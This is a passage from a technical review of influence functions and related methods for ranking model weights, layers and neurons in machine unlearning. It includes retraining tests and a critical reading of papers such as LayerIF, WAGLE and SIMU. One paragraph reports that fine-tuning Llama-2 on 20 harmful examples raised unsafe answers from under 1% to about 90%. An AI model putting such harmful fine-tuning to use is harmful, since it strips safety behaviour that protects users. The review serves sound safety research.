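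The method's main test removed 10% of the training pairs for a CLIP model with LoRA adapters. On a set of food photographs, adjusting the weights by the estimated influence gave 84.87% accuracy, while retraining took ten times as long and gave 84.93%. The close match is weak support for the method, because almost any small adjustment would have produced it. Accuracy stayed between 84.8% and 84.9% whether the removed pairs were random, supposedly valuable or supposedly harmful.

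The vision-language models in the CrossInf experiments produce text, and their fine-tuning loss has a separate term for each example, so the ordinary formula applies to their adapters. The contrastive version is needed to trace what an image encoder learned in its own earlier training.

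## Whether influence estimates predict how a model changes

The influence formula assumes that the model is at a minimum of its training loss and that the change to the training data is infinitesimal, so even an exact inverse Hessian would not guarantee a correct prediction. Researchers check the predictions by changing the training data, retraining the model and comparing the result with the estimate.

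### Retraining as a test

Leave-one-out retraining means retraining the model without one training example and measuring how the loss on a target changes. After repeating this for a few dozen examples, one can correlate the measured changes with the influence estimates. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation measures only how well their rankings agree.

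A single example hardly matters in a large training set, so many researchers remove a large group at once and report the linear datamodeling score. It takes four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, typically 100, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset, usually several times with different random seeds, and average the target's loss.
3. Predict each of these losses by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
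4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and results, and average it over many targets.

The earlier one-weight model is small enough to do this by hand. Its training points are (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 4), and its target is (3, 5).

| Points removed | Predicted change in target loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | −0.5 | −0.42 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | +0.5 | +0.78 |
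| (1, 3) and (2, 4) | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 4) | +0.5 | +7.5 |

With one point removed, the score is a perfect 1, although one prediction is more than a third too low. With two removed, the score falls to 0.5, and one prediction has the wrong sign. The point (2, 4) causes the problem. Its own influence is zero, but it limits how far the line moves when another point is removed, and adding up the points' separate influences leaves out that effect.

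The test is expensive for real models. Wang and colleagues had to fine-tune GPT-2 1,000 times to get the true values for one experiment.

### The first large tests

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining on networks of increasing size. The smallest, which classified iris flowers, had one hidden layer of five units, so they could compute its exact Hessian. The Spearman correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97 when they trained this network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Approximating the inverse Hessian made only a marginal difference, so most of the error had another cause.

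Their results for image classifiers were much worse. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a standard deep network. On small colour photographs, ResNet-50 reached 0.36 for the highest-loss image but only 0.09 for an image with a typical loss. Weight decay didn't always help. In ResNet-18, on the same photographs, the correlation was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

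The ImageNet result also casts doubt on the test itself. Basu and colleagues retrained from the existing weights for two more passes through the data. The same retraining with no image removed lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the procedures used to validate the estimates. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, later found that every attribution method they tried scored far lower when they removed a single example than when they removed a larger group. A poor leave-one-out result is therefore weak evidence against any particular method.

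### What the formula approximates instead

Bae and colleagues looked for the source of the mismatch. For a range of networks, they deleted 20 training examples, one at a time. They then moved from full retraining to the influence estimate in five stages and measured how far the model's outputs shifted at each stage. The table gives the results for a two-layer, text-only transformer.

| Part of the mismatch | What changes at this stage | Size |
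|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining begins at the current weights instead of from scratch | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | A penalty, equivalent to damping, keeps the weights near their current values | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | A new loss, already at its minimum, replaces the training loss | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | A straight-line approximation replaces the true response | 5.0 |
| Solver error | LiSSA replaces the exact inverse | 3.3 |

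Bae and colleagues regard only the last two as errors. The first three arise because the influence formula describes a different change to the model than the one retraining makes. Accounting for those three leaves the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

To construct it, begin with the current weights $\theta^s$, wherever training happened to stop. Replace every training label with the model's own current prediction. The weights $\theta^s$ now fit these labels as well as possible, so they are at a minimum even if training ended early. Add a penalty for moving away from $\theta^s$. Finally, change the weight of one example $z$ by $\varepsilon$ and find the new minimum:

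$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i), f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

Here $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the model's output on input $x_i$, and $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above the tangent at the old output. The divergence is zero when the output stays the same and can't be negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are. For squared error and the usual language-model loss, using the divergence is equivalent to replacing the labels as described.

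The derivative of this function at $\varepsilon = 0$ is $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$, the damped Gauss-Newton formula that most practical methods try to compute. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats this formula as an exact influence for the PBRF, whereas earlier work treated it as an approximate influence for retraining.

Suppose we stop training the one-weight model at a slope of 1.5, before it reaches 2, and delete (1, 3). Without damping, influence predicts a slope of 1.25 and the PBRF gives 1.2. Retraining gives 1.8, so the slope rises instead of falling, because the training still left to do would have raised it by more than the deletion lowers it. Compared with the 2 that full training would have reached, the deletion lowered the slope by 0.2, close to the drop of 0.25 that influence predicted.

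The same thing happened in real networks. On handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with retraining from scratch and with the PBRF:

| Network | Retraining, Pearson | PBRF, Pearson | PBRF, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, fully connected | −0.55 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
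| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Influence estimates agree impressively well with the PBRF, though in some networks they rank examples less accurately than the Pearson correlations suggest. Bae and colleagues also retrained twice, with and without the example, and took the difference, which cancels the effect of the extra training. On four datasets, this raised the Pearson correlation from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92.

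Whether the PBRF justifies using influence functions depends on the purpose. It works well for finding bad labels. Inspecting the fifth of the digits with the highest PBRF scores would uncover over 80% of the mislabelled ones. It is less useful to someone who has to delete a person's data and wants the model that training without those data would have produced. The strict definition of unlearning uses that retrained model as the standard, so the three large gaps count as errors again.

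### Tests on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. They fine-tuned two text-only models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, with LoRA adapters on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. For harmful answers from the tuned models, they checked whether the training example with the highest estimated influence was also harmful. When half the examples were harmful, the influence estimator DataInf was right 92.5% of the time on both models. When only 8% were, it was right 7.3% of the time on Llama and 10% on Mistral, about as often as guessing would be. Comparing the models' internal representations of the examples was right 97.7% and 96% of the time.

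Li and colleagues assumed which examples should be influential, so this is not a retraining test. Their fine-tuning results do support the assumption for the harmful examples as a group, which suggests that the influence scores missed examples that mattered. After training on harmless data alone, Llama gave unsafe answers to 0.48% of harmful requests, as judged by a classifier. Adding 20 harmful examples raised this to about 90%.

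The approximations may have caused the failure. Li and colleagues tested DataInf, LiSSA and the plain dot product, but not EK-FAC. LiSSA gave almost the same results as the dot product, as Kwon and colleagues had also found. Li and colleagues suspect that DataInf's earlier success on arithmetic problems came from matching gradients, because the dot product was right 98% of the time on similar problems in Llama-2-7B. But Kwon and colleagues had found the dot product far worse than DataInf in Llama-2-13B, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

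Li and colleagues' most fundamental objection is that changes in weights do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data and on harmful data moved the weights the same distance, 0.13, but the share of unsafe answers changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.7 with the harmful data. This is a weak argument against influence functions, because they multiply the change in weights by the target's gradient and so account for the direction of the change. It is a better argument against judging a component's importance by how far its weights move during training.

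In 2025, Humane and colleagues ran a more direct test with EK-FAC. They removed the 10% of worked mathematics solutions that looked least useful and most harmful, then fine-tuned the text-only model Llama-3-8B on the rest. The model solved 81.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78.4% after random removal and 77.2% after training on all the solutions. The advantage could be partly noise, because they trained once per setting and removing a random tenth also appeared to help by more than a point. The selection made with Llama did not consistently improve a Qwen model.

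### Following the training run

If the problem is that the formula ignores the course of training, one can differentiate through training itself. SOURCE, a method from Bae, Lin and colleagues, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It needs only a few saved copies of the model, six in their experiments, and takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC.

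SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the classical assumptions fail. In one test, Bae, Lin and colleagues trained networks for only three passes through data with many wrong labels. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that adds up gradient products during training. In another test, they trained on one dataset and then on a second, and estimated how the first had affected the final model. The influence formula cannot separate the two stages, so they had to pool the data and treat the final weights as optimal for both. This is a serious limitation for vision-language models, whose makers usually train the language model first and connect it to images later.

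Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the exact derivative of the target loss with respect to the weight on each training example. They start with the gradient of the target loss at the final model weights and work backwards through every training step. At each step, they calculate how extra weight on each example in the batch would have changed the target loss through that update, then carry the gradient back one step. Finally, they add up each example's contributions across the steps.

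Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the training data and reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a text-only model that they fine-tuned with LoRA, they reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Their test is stricter than most because they fix the random seed and the data order and predict what would have happened in that particular run. On the usual test, which averages over seeds, Wang and colleagues scored about 0.5 in many settings with ASTRA.

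For each target, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model. It also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and need adjusting first.

The results show that the derivative contains much information about the effects of small changes to the data, and that the usual formula loses much of it. Calculating the derivative more accurately cannot remove all the error, however. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped 20% of the data instead of 1%, the predictions became worse even though the derivative was exact.

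### From a slight reweighting to a long unlearning run

Like the PBRF, Balaji and colleagues' safety unlearning starts from the current weights and discourages changes to the model's other behaviour. The three gaps that account for most of the difference between influence estimates and retraining should therefore matter less here. Influence may be a better guide to choosing components for this kind of unlearning than the leave-one-out results suggest.

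The linearisation error remains, and it grows with the size of the change. Bae and colleagues saw it rise sharply as they removed more data. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) prove in *When unlearning is free* that, for small forget sets, the error grows no faster than the square of the fraction of data removed, while the effect usually grows in proportion to that fraction. Removing 2% of the data instead of 1% would then double the effect and could quadruple the error. The proof assumes that the loss is strictly convex, which is not true of transformers.

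Unlearning also goes further than deletion, which only removes an example's effect on the weights. Raising the example's loss is like giving it a large negative weight. In the one-weight model, the influence of (1, 3) on the slope is 0.5 per unit of $\varepsilon$, so at $\varepsilon = -1$ the predicted slope is 1.5, while the true minimum is at 1. At $\varepsilon = -1.5$ the prediction is 1.25 and the true value is −1. Below −2 there is no minimum, and the slope diverges as training continues. Balaji and colleagues' other loss terms and their limit of 1,000 steps restrain the model, but the scores they calculate before the first step contain no information about where it will end up.

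The model's state before unlearning can also make the scores misleading. If the model is already nearly certain of a harmful answer, the gradient stays tiny until unlearning has begun to work. If the model never trained on the forget set, the gradient may be large because of things like the wording or layout of the answers, which have little to do with dangerous knowledge. In both cases, the components that matter after 300 steps may differ from those that scored highest at the start. Scoring takes little compute, so one could repeat it during the run to see whether the selection changes.

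### When a ranking survives the errors

Selecting components requires only their order, which does not change if an error rescales all the scores equally or is small compared with the gaps between them. The top of a ranking may also be more reliable than the rest. In the small digit classifier with weight decay, Basu and colleagues found that the estimates agreed well with retraining for the most influential examples and much less well for examples around the 30th percentile. A method that keeps only a few components with scores far above the rest is therefore safer than one that must choose among many components with similar, middling scores. A few extreme values can still distort an average, so Humane and colleagues required training examples to qualify on both their average score and their average rank.

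Errors that differ from one component to another are more dangerous, and DataInf's error against exact influence can be of this kind. Damping is another source of such errors. In the PBRF, damping penalizes moving the weights away from their current values. The usual implementations set damping separately for each layer, so the strength of this penalty varies between layers. A layer can then score highly partly because its penalty is weak, although the actual unlearning run has no such penalty.

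Curvature can also reverse a ranking that is correct for small changes. Suppose that moving component A by a distance $d$ raises the probe loss by $3d - d^2$, and moving component B by the same distance raises it by $d + d^2$. Their first-order scores are 3 and 1, which rank A above B. This ranking is correct at a distance of 0.1, where moving A raises the loss by 0.29 and moving B raises it by 0.11. At 1.5 the ranking is wrong, because moving A raises the loss by 2.25 and moving B raises it by 3.75.

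None of the retraining tests described here would detect such a reversal, because they compare training examples using influence summed over the whole model, and errors in different layers can cancel in that sum. The tests also used image classifiers, text-only models and other small networks, not vision-language models. The linear datamodeling score could be adapted to components by choosing random, equal-sized sets of layer-module pairs, running the unlearning on each set separately, and correlating the resulting cross-modal transfer with the sum of the scores in each set. This would take many unlearning runs, but each would train only a few adapters.

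## Turning influence into a score for each component

To rank components instead of training examples, researchers keep the examples fixed and compare how much of their influence passes through each part of the model. Some reweight the data, as in the original formula, and record the effect through one layer at a time. Others perturb the model's weights and estimate how the loss on the forget set would change.

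### Adding up influence within a layer

Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *LAYERIF*, score whole layers of text-only language models. They take training and validation examples from one task. For each layer $l$ and training example $z_i$, they restrict the gradients and the Hessian to that layer's weights and compute

$$I^{(l)}(z_i) = \sum_{j} \nabla_l L(z_j^{\text{val}})^\top H_l^{-1}\, \nabla_l L(z_i)$$

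Apart from a missing minus sign, this is one layer's term in the usual sum over layers, added up over the validation examples. The layer's score is the total for the training examples with positive values:

$$S^{(l)} = \sum_{i:\; I^{(l)}(z_i) > 0} I^{(l)}(z_i)$$

Askari and colleagues computed the influences with DataInf, though the formulas work with any estimator.

Which layer ranks first can depend on how the influences are added up. Suppose two training examples have influences of 3 and −3 through layer A, and of 2 and 2 through layer B. Layer B ranks first if the signed values are summed (4 against 0), but layer A ranks first if the absolute values are summed (6 against 4).

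| | Plain sum | Sum of positive values | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A (3 and −3) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Layer B (2 and 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

LayerIF's rule ranks layer B first, while CrossInf, by Balaji and colleagues, adds up absolute values, which would rank layer A first. Researchers have disagreed before about cancellation between positive and negative influences. In 2022, researchers argued from cancellation that a language model's first layers are the best place to compute the influence of training examples. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found that argument unreliable, and in its experiments the middle attention layers gave better estimates.

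Askari and colleagues first used their scores to distribute LoRA experts among layers. These experts are small adapters, and a trained router picks a few of them in each layer for each token. In the main test, they divided 160 experts among the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. Each layer got one, and they allocated the other 128 in proportion to the layer scores raised to a chosen power. They compared this method with MoLA, which fixes a pattern in advance, and AlphaLoRA, which uses only the weight matrices and no data. The table gives percentage accuracy after fine-tuning.

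| Allocation | Paraphrase | Grammar | Science | Common sense | OpenBookQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaLoRA | 75.30 | 82.07 | 78.52 | 82.06 | 84.60 | 80.51 |
| MoLA, 5 experts in every layer | 80.64 | 85.14 | 72.75 | 79.93 | 83.80 | 80.45 |
| MoLA, from 8 in the lowest layers to 2 in the highest | 80.70 | 84.56 | 76.39 | 81.00 | 82.20 | 80.97 |
| LayerIF, positive influences | 82.49 | 83.60 | 75.04 | 80.26 | 87.40 | 81.76 |
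| LayerIF, top quarter of examples | 82.63 | 83.80 | 79.59 | 80.75 | 84.60 | 82.27 |
| LayerIF, all influences | 81.63 | 84.47 | 77.61 | 80.34 | 85.20 | 81.85 |

The best version of LayerIF averaged 82.27, compared with 80.97 for the best competitor, but it scored below at least one competitor on grammar and common sense and tied with AlphaLoRA on OpenBookQA. It is the best of three versions, all compared on the same test results. Summing only the positive influences instead of all of them made little difference on average, but the difference on the science questions was 2.6 points. On Gemma-7B, LayerIF averaged 87.81 and the best competitor 87.47.

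The other application was pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it smaller. Layer scores can be used to set how many weights each layer loses. Askari and colleagues removed half of Mistral-7B's weights with each of three pruning methods. The average accuracy was 58.81 with LayerIF's allocation and 58.52 when every layer lost the same share. On Gemma-7B, LayerIF averaged 45.62 and its closest competitor 45.45, and the lead came entirely from one of the three pruning methods. Gains this small are weak evidence that the scores identify the right layers.

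The scores sometimes jumped erratically from one layer to the next, so Askari and colleagues smoothed them over a window of seven neighbouring layers before using them to guide pruning. When they removed 70% of Mistral-7B's weights, smoothing raised accuracy in 13 of 15 settings, by up to 1.8%. This suggests that adjacent layers differ less than the raw scores implied, since smoothing away real differences should have lowered accuracy.

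*TraceNAS* (2026), which presents a rival pruning method, objects that LayerIF perturbs one layer at a time and so cannot capture the joint effect of pruning several. This is a fair objection to any method that ignores the curvature that links layers. If two layers can each compensate for the other, both may look dispensable even though the model needs one of them.

### Two readings of a high score

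Askari and colleagues take a high score to mean that a layer is undertrained. They reason that reweighting a few examples should barely affect a layer that has finished learning a task. Balaji and colleagues take a high score to mean that a component is important for carrying unlearning from one modality to the other.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because both describe leverage, meaning that a small change to the data would move the loss a good deal through that component. An undertrained layer has leverage because training would still change it. But neither reading shows that the model, as it stands, needs the layer. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between two common ways of scoring layers. One disables part of a layer and measures the rise in loss, which shows how much the model depends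 on that part. The other fine-tunes the model with LoRA and measures how large an update each layer receives. A layer can score high on either measure and low on the other. An influence score is closer to the size of the update, since both depend on the direction of a new task's gradients.

It is hard to say which reading LayerIF's results support, because Askari and colleagues state their sign convention in two ways. They say that examples with positive influence raise the validation loss when they define the method, but that examples with negative influence raise it when they describe the allocation of experts. The printed formula agrees with the second statement, since it has no minus sign and a positive value therefore means that extra weight on the example would lower the loss. They then reverse the sign of every layer's score on the grounds that higher scores are "less negative", but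 each score is a sum of positive numbers and cannot be negative. The most likely explanation is that their program follows DataInf's usual convention, in which helpful examples have negative values, and sums those values.

The confusion is harmless for expert allocation, because the layers with the largest totals, whatever their sign, get the most experts. It matters more for pruning. The printed formula removes more weights from layers with higher scores, which fits the idea that such layers are undertrained, but the paper's introduction describes heavier pruning where the total influence is low. Anyone reusing the scores should first check the direction on a small example.

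### Which layers an example acts through

Influence can be spread across the layers quite differently for different inputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports that in a text-only model with 52 billion parameters, influence was nearly uniform across layers when averaged over many queries, but not for individual queries. The influence of the training data was concentrated in the upper layers when the model completed a famous quotation, and in the middle layers for translation and role-play.

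The same work searched for the most influential training passages using only the upper, middle or lower third of the layers. One query had the model complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". With the upper third, the top passage defined retail inflation in India and named the index several times. With the lower third, it was a news report on the latest figures for the index. Both passages share the answer's wording. With the middle third, the top passage was a list of economic indicators that covered the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence. It shares the query's subject but much less of its wording.

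These calculations covered only the feed-forward weights, and a few printed passages are anecdotal evidence. Still, they suggest that a layer ranking depends heavily on the contents of the forget set. The upper layers could rank first for a set of passages the model has memorized, and the middle layers for a set of requests on the same topic in varied wording. An image of a bomb and a written question about bombs share a subject but no wording, so the modalities would probably overlap in the middle layers if the pattern holds in vision-language models.

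### Measuring how attention heads respond to a shift in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure a component's response to a change in the data without computing an inverse Hessian. They let the weights fluctuate at random around their trained values $w^*$, with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-c\,L(w) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, and the constants $c$ and $\kappa$ control how strongly the fluctuations avoid high losses and stay near the starting point. Now suppose the training data shift slightly, say towards legal text. The susceptibility of a component $C$ to this shift is

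$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, \Delta L)$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in the training loss when only the weights in $C$ fluctuate, and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Baker and colleagues prove that this covariance, measured with the original data, gives the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ would change as the shift begins, up to a constant factor.

Replacing $\phi_C$ with the loss on a target example and $\Delta L$ with the loss on a training example turns the formula into a Bayesian version of the influence function. For small fluctuations, each loss changes by its gradient times the change in the weights, so the covariance of the two losses is the target's gradient times the covariance matrix of the weights times the training example's gradient. The covariance matrix takes the place of the inverse Hessian because the weights fluctuate widely where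 the loss is flat and little where it is steep.

Because the measurement is tied to the overall training loss, it also detects examples that the model fits exactly, which ordinary influence misses. In the earlier model with one weight, the point (2, 4) has no influence on anything because it lies exactly on the fitted line. If the slope fluctuates around 2 with variance $\sigma^2$, however, the susceptibility to (2, 4) is $-2\sigma^4$, twice the magnitude of the $+\sigma^4$ for (1, 1) and (1, 3). Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the component helps to predict the example, and a positive one as a sign that it works against that prediction.

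They applied the method to the 16 attention heads of a two-layer, text-only transformer with 3 million parameters. They estimated each head's susceptibility to 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, such as patents and code, and then looked for the main patterns of variation across heads. The strongest pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, and it was nearly the same for every head. It mostly reflected where words begin and end.

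The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variation, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text, from all the other heads. Earlier work on the same model had identified the same five. The split appeared in all four models that the group trained from different random starting points, which is good evidence that it is real.

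This result suggests that ranking components by a single total may reveal little about what each one does if nearly all of the response is common to all of them. A sensible precaution would be to compute the scores again with harmless, unrelated examples and see which components stand out only for the forget set.

Sampling the weights takes much more computation than a closed-form score because each component needs its own set of samples. Baker and colleagues paid about \$2,000 to score all 384 heads of a model with 410 million parameters, and about \$5,000 for the same number of heads in a model with 1.4 billion. They say the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood and advise against comparing the size of responses to different shifts in the data. The responses to individual tokens correlated very little with the change in loss after disabling a head, so the two methods measure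 different things. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the approach to a text-only model with 14 million parameters and finds 510 interpretable clusters of tokens. About half match features found with sparse autoencoders, a separate tool for breaking down a model's activations. The clusters remained coherent when the responses came from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### A score for each weight

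Reweighting data is a roundabout way to choose weights for unlearning. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, start from the weights themselves. They multiply each weight of a text-only model by a factor $\epsilon_i$, initially 1, and ask how the forget loss $\ell_f$ would respond to a small change in that factor. The model should also stay useful, so they require the weights to keep minimising the retain loss $\ell_r$. This gives one optimisation problem inside another:

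$$\text{find}\quad \ell_f\big(\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon)\big) - \ell_f\big(\theta^*(\mathbf 1)\big) \qquad \text{where}\quad \theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\, \ell_r(\epsilon\odot\theta)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight is multiplied by its own factor, and $\theta^*(\mathbf 1)$ is the original model, $\theta_o$. For factors close to 1, a first-order approximation of the change in forget loss is

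$$(\epsilon - \mathbf 1)^\top \left[\mathrm{diag}(\theta_o) + \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\right] \nabla \ell_f(\theta_o)$$

The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of scaling the weights. The second is the effect of readjusting them to keep the retain loss at its minimum. To find it, Jia and colleagues use the same idea as in the derivation of the influence function: the gradient of the retain loss must be zero at the minimum for every value of $\epsilon$. Differentiating that condition gives the implicit gradient,

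$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla^2_{\epsilon\theta}\,\ell_r\,\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\,\ell_r\big]^{-1} \approx -\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\nabla \ell_r(\theta_o)\big)$$

The approximation replaces the Hessian with a single number $\gamma$ times the identity matrix, and it simplifies the mixed second derivative to the gradient of the retain loss. Substituting the result and perturbing one weight at a time gives the score

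$$S_i \;\propto\; \theta_i\,[\nabla \ell_f]_i \;-\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,[\nabla \ell_r]_i\,[\nabla \ell_f]_i$$

One term of $S_i$, the weight times its forget gradient, is a standard pruning score that estimates how much the forget loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The other term is an influence function restricted to one weight, with $\gamma$ in place of the Hessian. It estimates how counting the retain data more heavily would change the forget loss through that weight alone. WAGLE ranks the weights by the absolute value of $S_i$ and trains only the top ones.

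The derivation has a serious flaw, because solving the inner problem exactly makes every score zero. If we multiply the slope in the one-weight model by 1.1 and refit the line, the weight falls from 2 to about 1.82, the product is 2 again, and the model makes the same predictions as before. The same happens with any weight in any model, because refitting can undo multiplication by any factor except zero. WAGLE gets nonzero scores because it leaves out the part of the mixed derivative that contains the curvature. If that part were included, with the Hessian still equal to $\gamma$ times the identity, the pruning term would cancel and only the influence term would remain. The score is therefore better understood as a plausible combination of two heuristics, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

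The balance between those heuristics depends almost entirely on $\gamma$, which Jia and colleagues set to $10^{-6}$ in some tasks and $10^{6}$ in others. For a weight of 0.02, the influence term is larger than the pruning term whenever the retain gradient exceeds $0.02\,\gamma$, which is $2 \times 10^{-8}$ at the smaller setting and 20,000 at the larger. WAGLE thus ranks weights mostly by gradient products in some tasks and purely by the pruning score in others. Jia and colleagues explain that $\gamma$ should be smaller when the retain set better represents the original training data, but they acknowledge that they have no precise way to estimate $\gamma$.

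### How well the selected weights unlearn

The main experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictional authors. Jia and colleagues started with a Llama-2-7B-chat model that had learned about all the authors, then tried to make it forget a tenth of them. They combined each way of selecting weights with three unlearning methods. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. NPO treats the answers to be forgotten as rejected examples in preference training. PO trains the model to give replies such as "I don't know". Each cell below shows average forgetting, then average usefulness on other questions. Higher is better for both. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.245 for forgetting and 0.904 for usefulness.

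| Weights trained | GradDiff | NPO | PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.516 / 0.812 | 0.958 / 0.562 | 0.723 / 0.889 |
| Random selection | 0.495 / 0.809 | 0.955 / 0.423 | 0.719 / 0.877 |
| Largest weights | 0.249 / 0.902 | 0.267 / 0.896 | 0.588 / 0.473 |
| Wanda | 0.275 / 0.882 | 0.329 / 0.863 | 0.663 / 0.706 |
| WAGLE | 0.535 / 0.813 | 0.960 / 0.619 | 0.742 / 0.894 |

In every column, WAGLE did better than training all the weights, usually by about two points or less. The gain was larger with NPO, where WAGLE left the model noticeably more useful at the same level of forgetting. The most informative comparison is with random selection, over which WAGLE improved forgetting by 0.039 with GradDiff, 0.005 with NPO and 0.024 with PO. With NPO, it also kept much more of the model's usefulness (0.619 compared with 0.423).

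Selecting the largest weights, or those that the pruning method Wanda scores highest, worked badly. With GradDiff, training only the largest weights left the model almost unchanged. Jia and colleagues argue that pruning methods fail here because they ignore the forget loss, but random selection also ignores it and did nearly as well as training every weight, so large weights must be a poor choice for some other reason. Comparing WAGLE only with Wanda or magnitude selection would have greatly overstated its benefit.

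The other large test has the same limitation. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, and the score for forgetting is the share of wrong answers. MMLU measures general knowledge. The model, Zephyr-7B-beta, is also text-only.

| Weights trained | GradDiff: wrong answers on WMDP | GradDiff: MMLU accuracy | NPO: wrong answers on WMDP | NPO: MMLU accuracy |
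|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.656 | 0.446 | 0.687 | 0.375 |
| Largest weights | 0.503 | 0.548 | 0.602 | 0.495 |
| Wanda | 0.531 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.552 |
| WAGLE | 0.687 | 0.553 | 0.703 | 0.503 |

Before unlearning, the model got 46% of the WMDP questions wrong and scored 0.582 on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. WAGLE gave better results on both tests than training all the weights, and its gains on MMLU, of 11 and 13 points, are substantial. But there was no comparison with a random selection of weights, so these gains may come simply from changing fewer weights.

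WAGLE works best when it selects between 80% and 95% of the weights, so it is better described as a way to find the minority of weights to leave alone than as a way to locate knowledge. With 80% selected on TOFU, the value and output matrices in attention and the feed-forward parts contained more than their share of the selected weights, while the query and key matrices contained less. Early and middle layers also had more selected weights than late ones. Scoring took about 4 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for the unlearning itself.

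### Selecting neurons

SIMU (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025), a method designed for text-only models, scores the neurons in the feed-forward layers. For each example the model should forget, it raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in a few steps, records the gradient of the loss at each step, and multiplies the average gradient by the normal activation. The result approximates the total change in loss from switching the neuron on, so unlike an influence score, it does not assume that the change is small. SIMU then trains all of the attention layers but only the highest-scoring neurons in the feed-forward layers.

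The formula as printed also has a sign problem. It uses the loss on the forget answer, so a neuron that helps produce that answer gets a negative score, but the rule selects neurons with high positive scores. This may be a mistake in the text, since the method it extends is designed to find neurons that contribute to recalling private information.

On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, selecting neurons raised the share of exact answers on the retain set from 72% to 78%, but it also raised the share on the forget set from 10% to 20%. The combined score barely changed, from 0.7957 to 0.7963. On LUME, another unlearning benchmark, the combined score rose from 0.607 to 0.659. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare the selected neurons with a random set, so the improvement on LUME could again come from training less of the model.

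The share of neurons selected differed widely between models. In Llama-2-7B, SIMU marked 722 of 131,072 neurons as critical on TOFU and 1,870 on LUME, or about 1% of the total. In OLMo-1B, it marked 90% on TOFU and 70% on LUME. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the forget data are more concentrated in Llama. The selection rule may also be partly responsible, because it compares each neuron with the highest-scoring one in its layer, so a single extreme neuron can exclude almost all the others.

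They also tested leaving out neurons that matter for both the forget and the retain set. Including these neurons gave slightly better results, which suggests that the two kinds of knowledge overlap too much to separate cleanly at the level of neurons.

### Whether two estimators give the same ranking

If a ranking of layers reflects a real property of the model, two reasonable methods should roughly agree on it. Askari and colleagues report one of the few direct checks of this. They allocated experts to layers using DataInf, then again using TracIn, which does not correct for curvature. The Spearman correlations between the two allocations were as follows.

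| Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.22 |
| Grammar | 0.44 |
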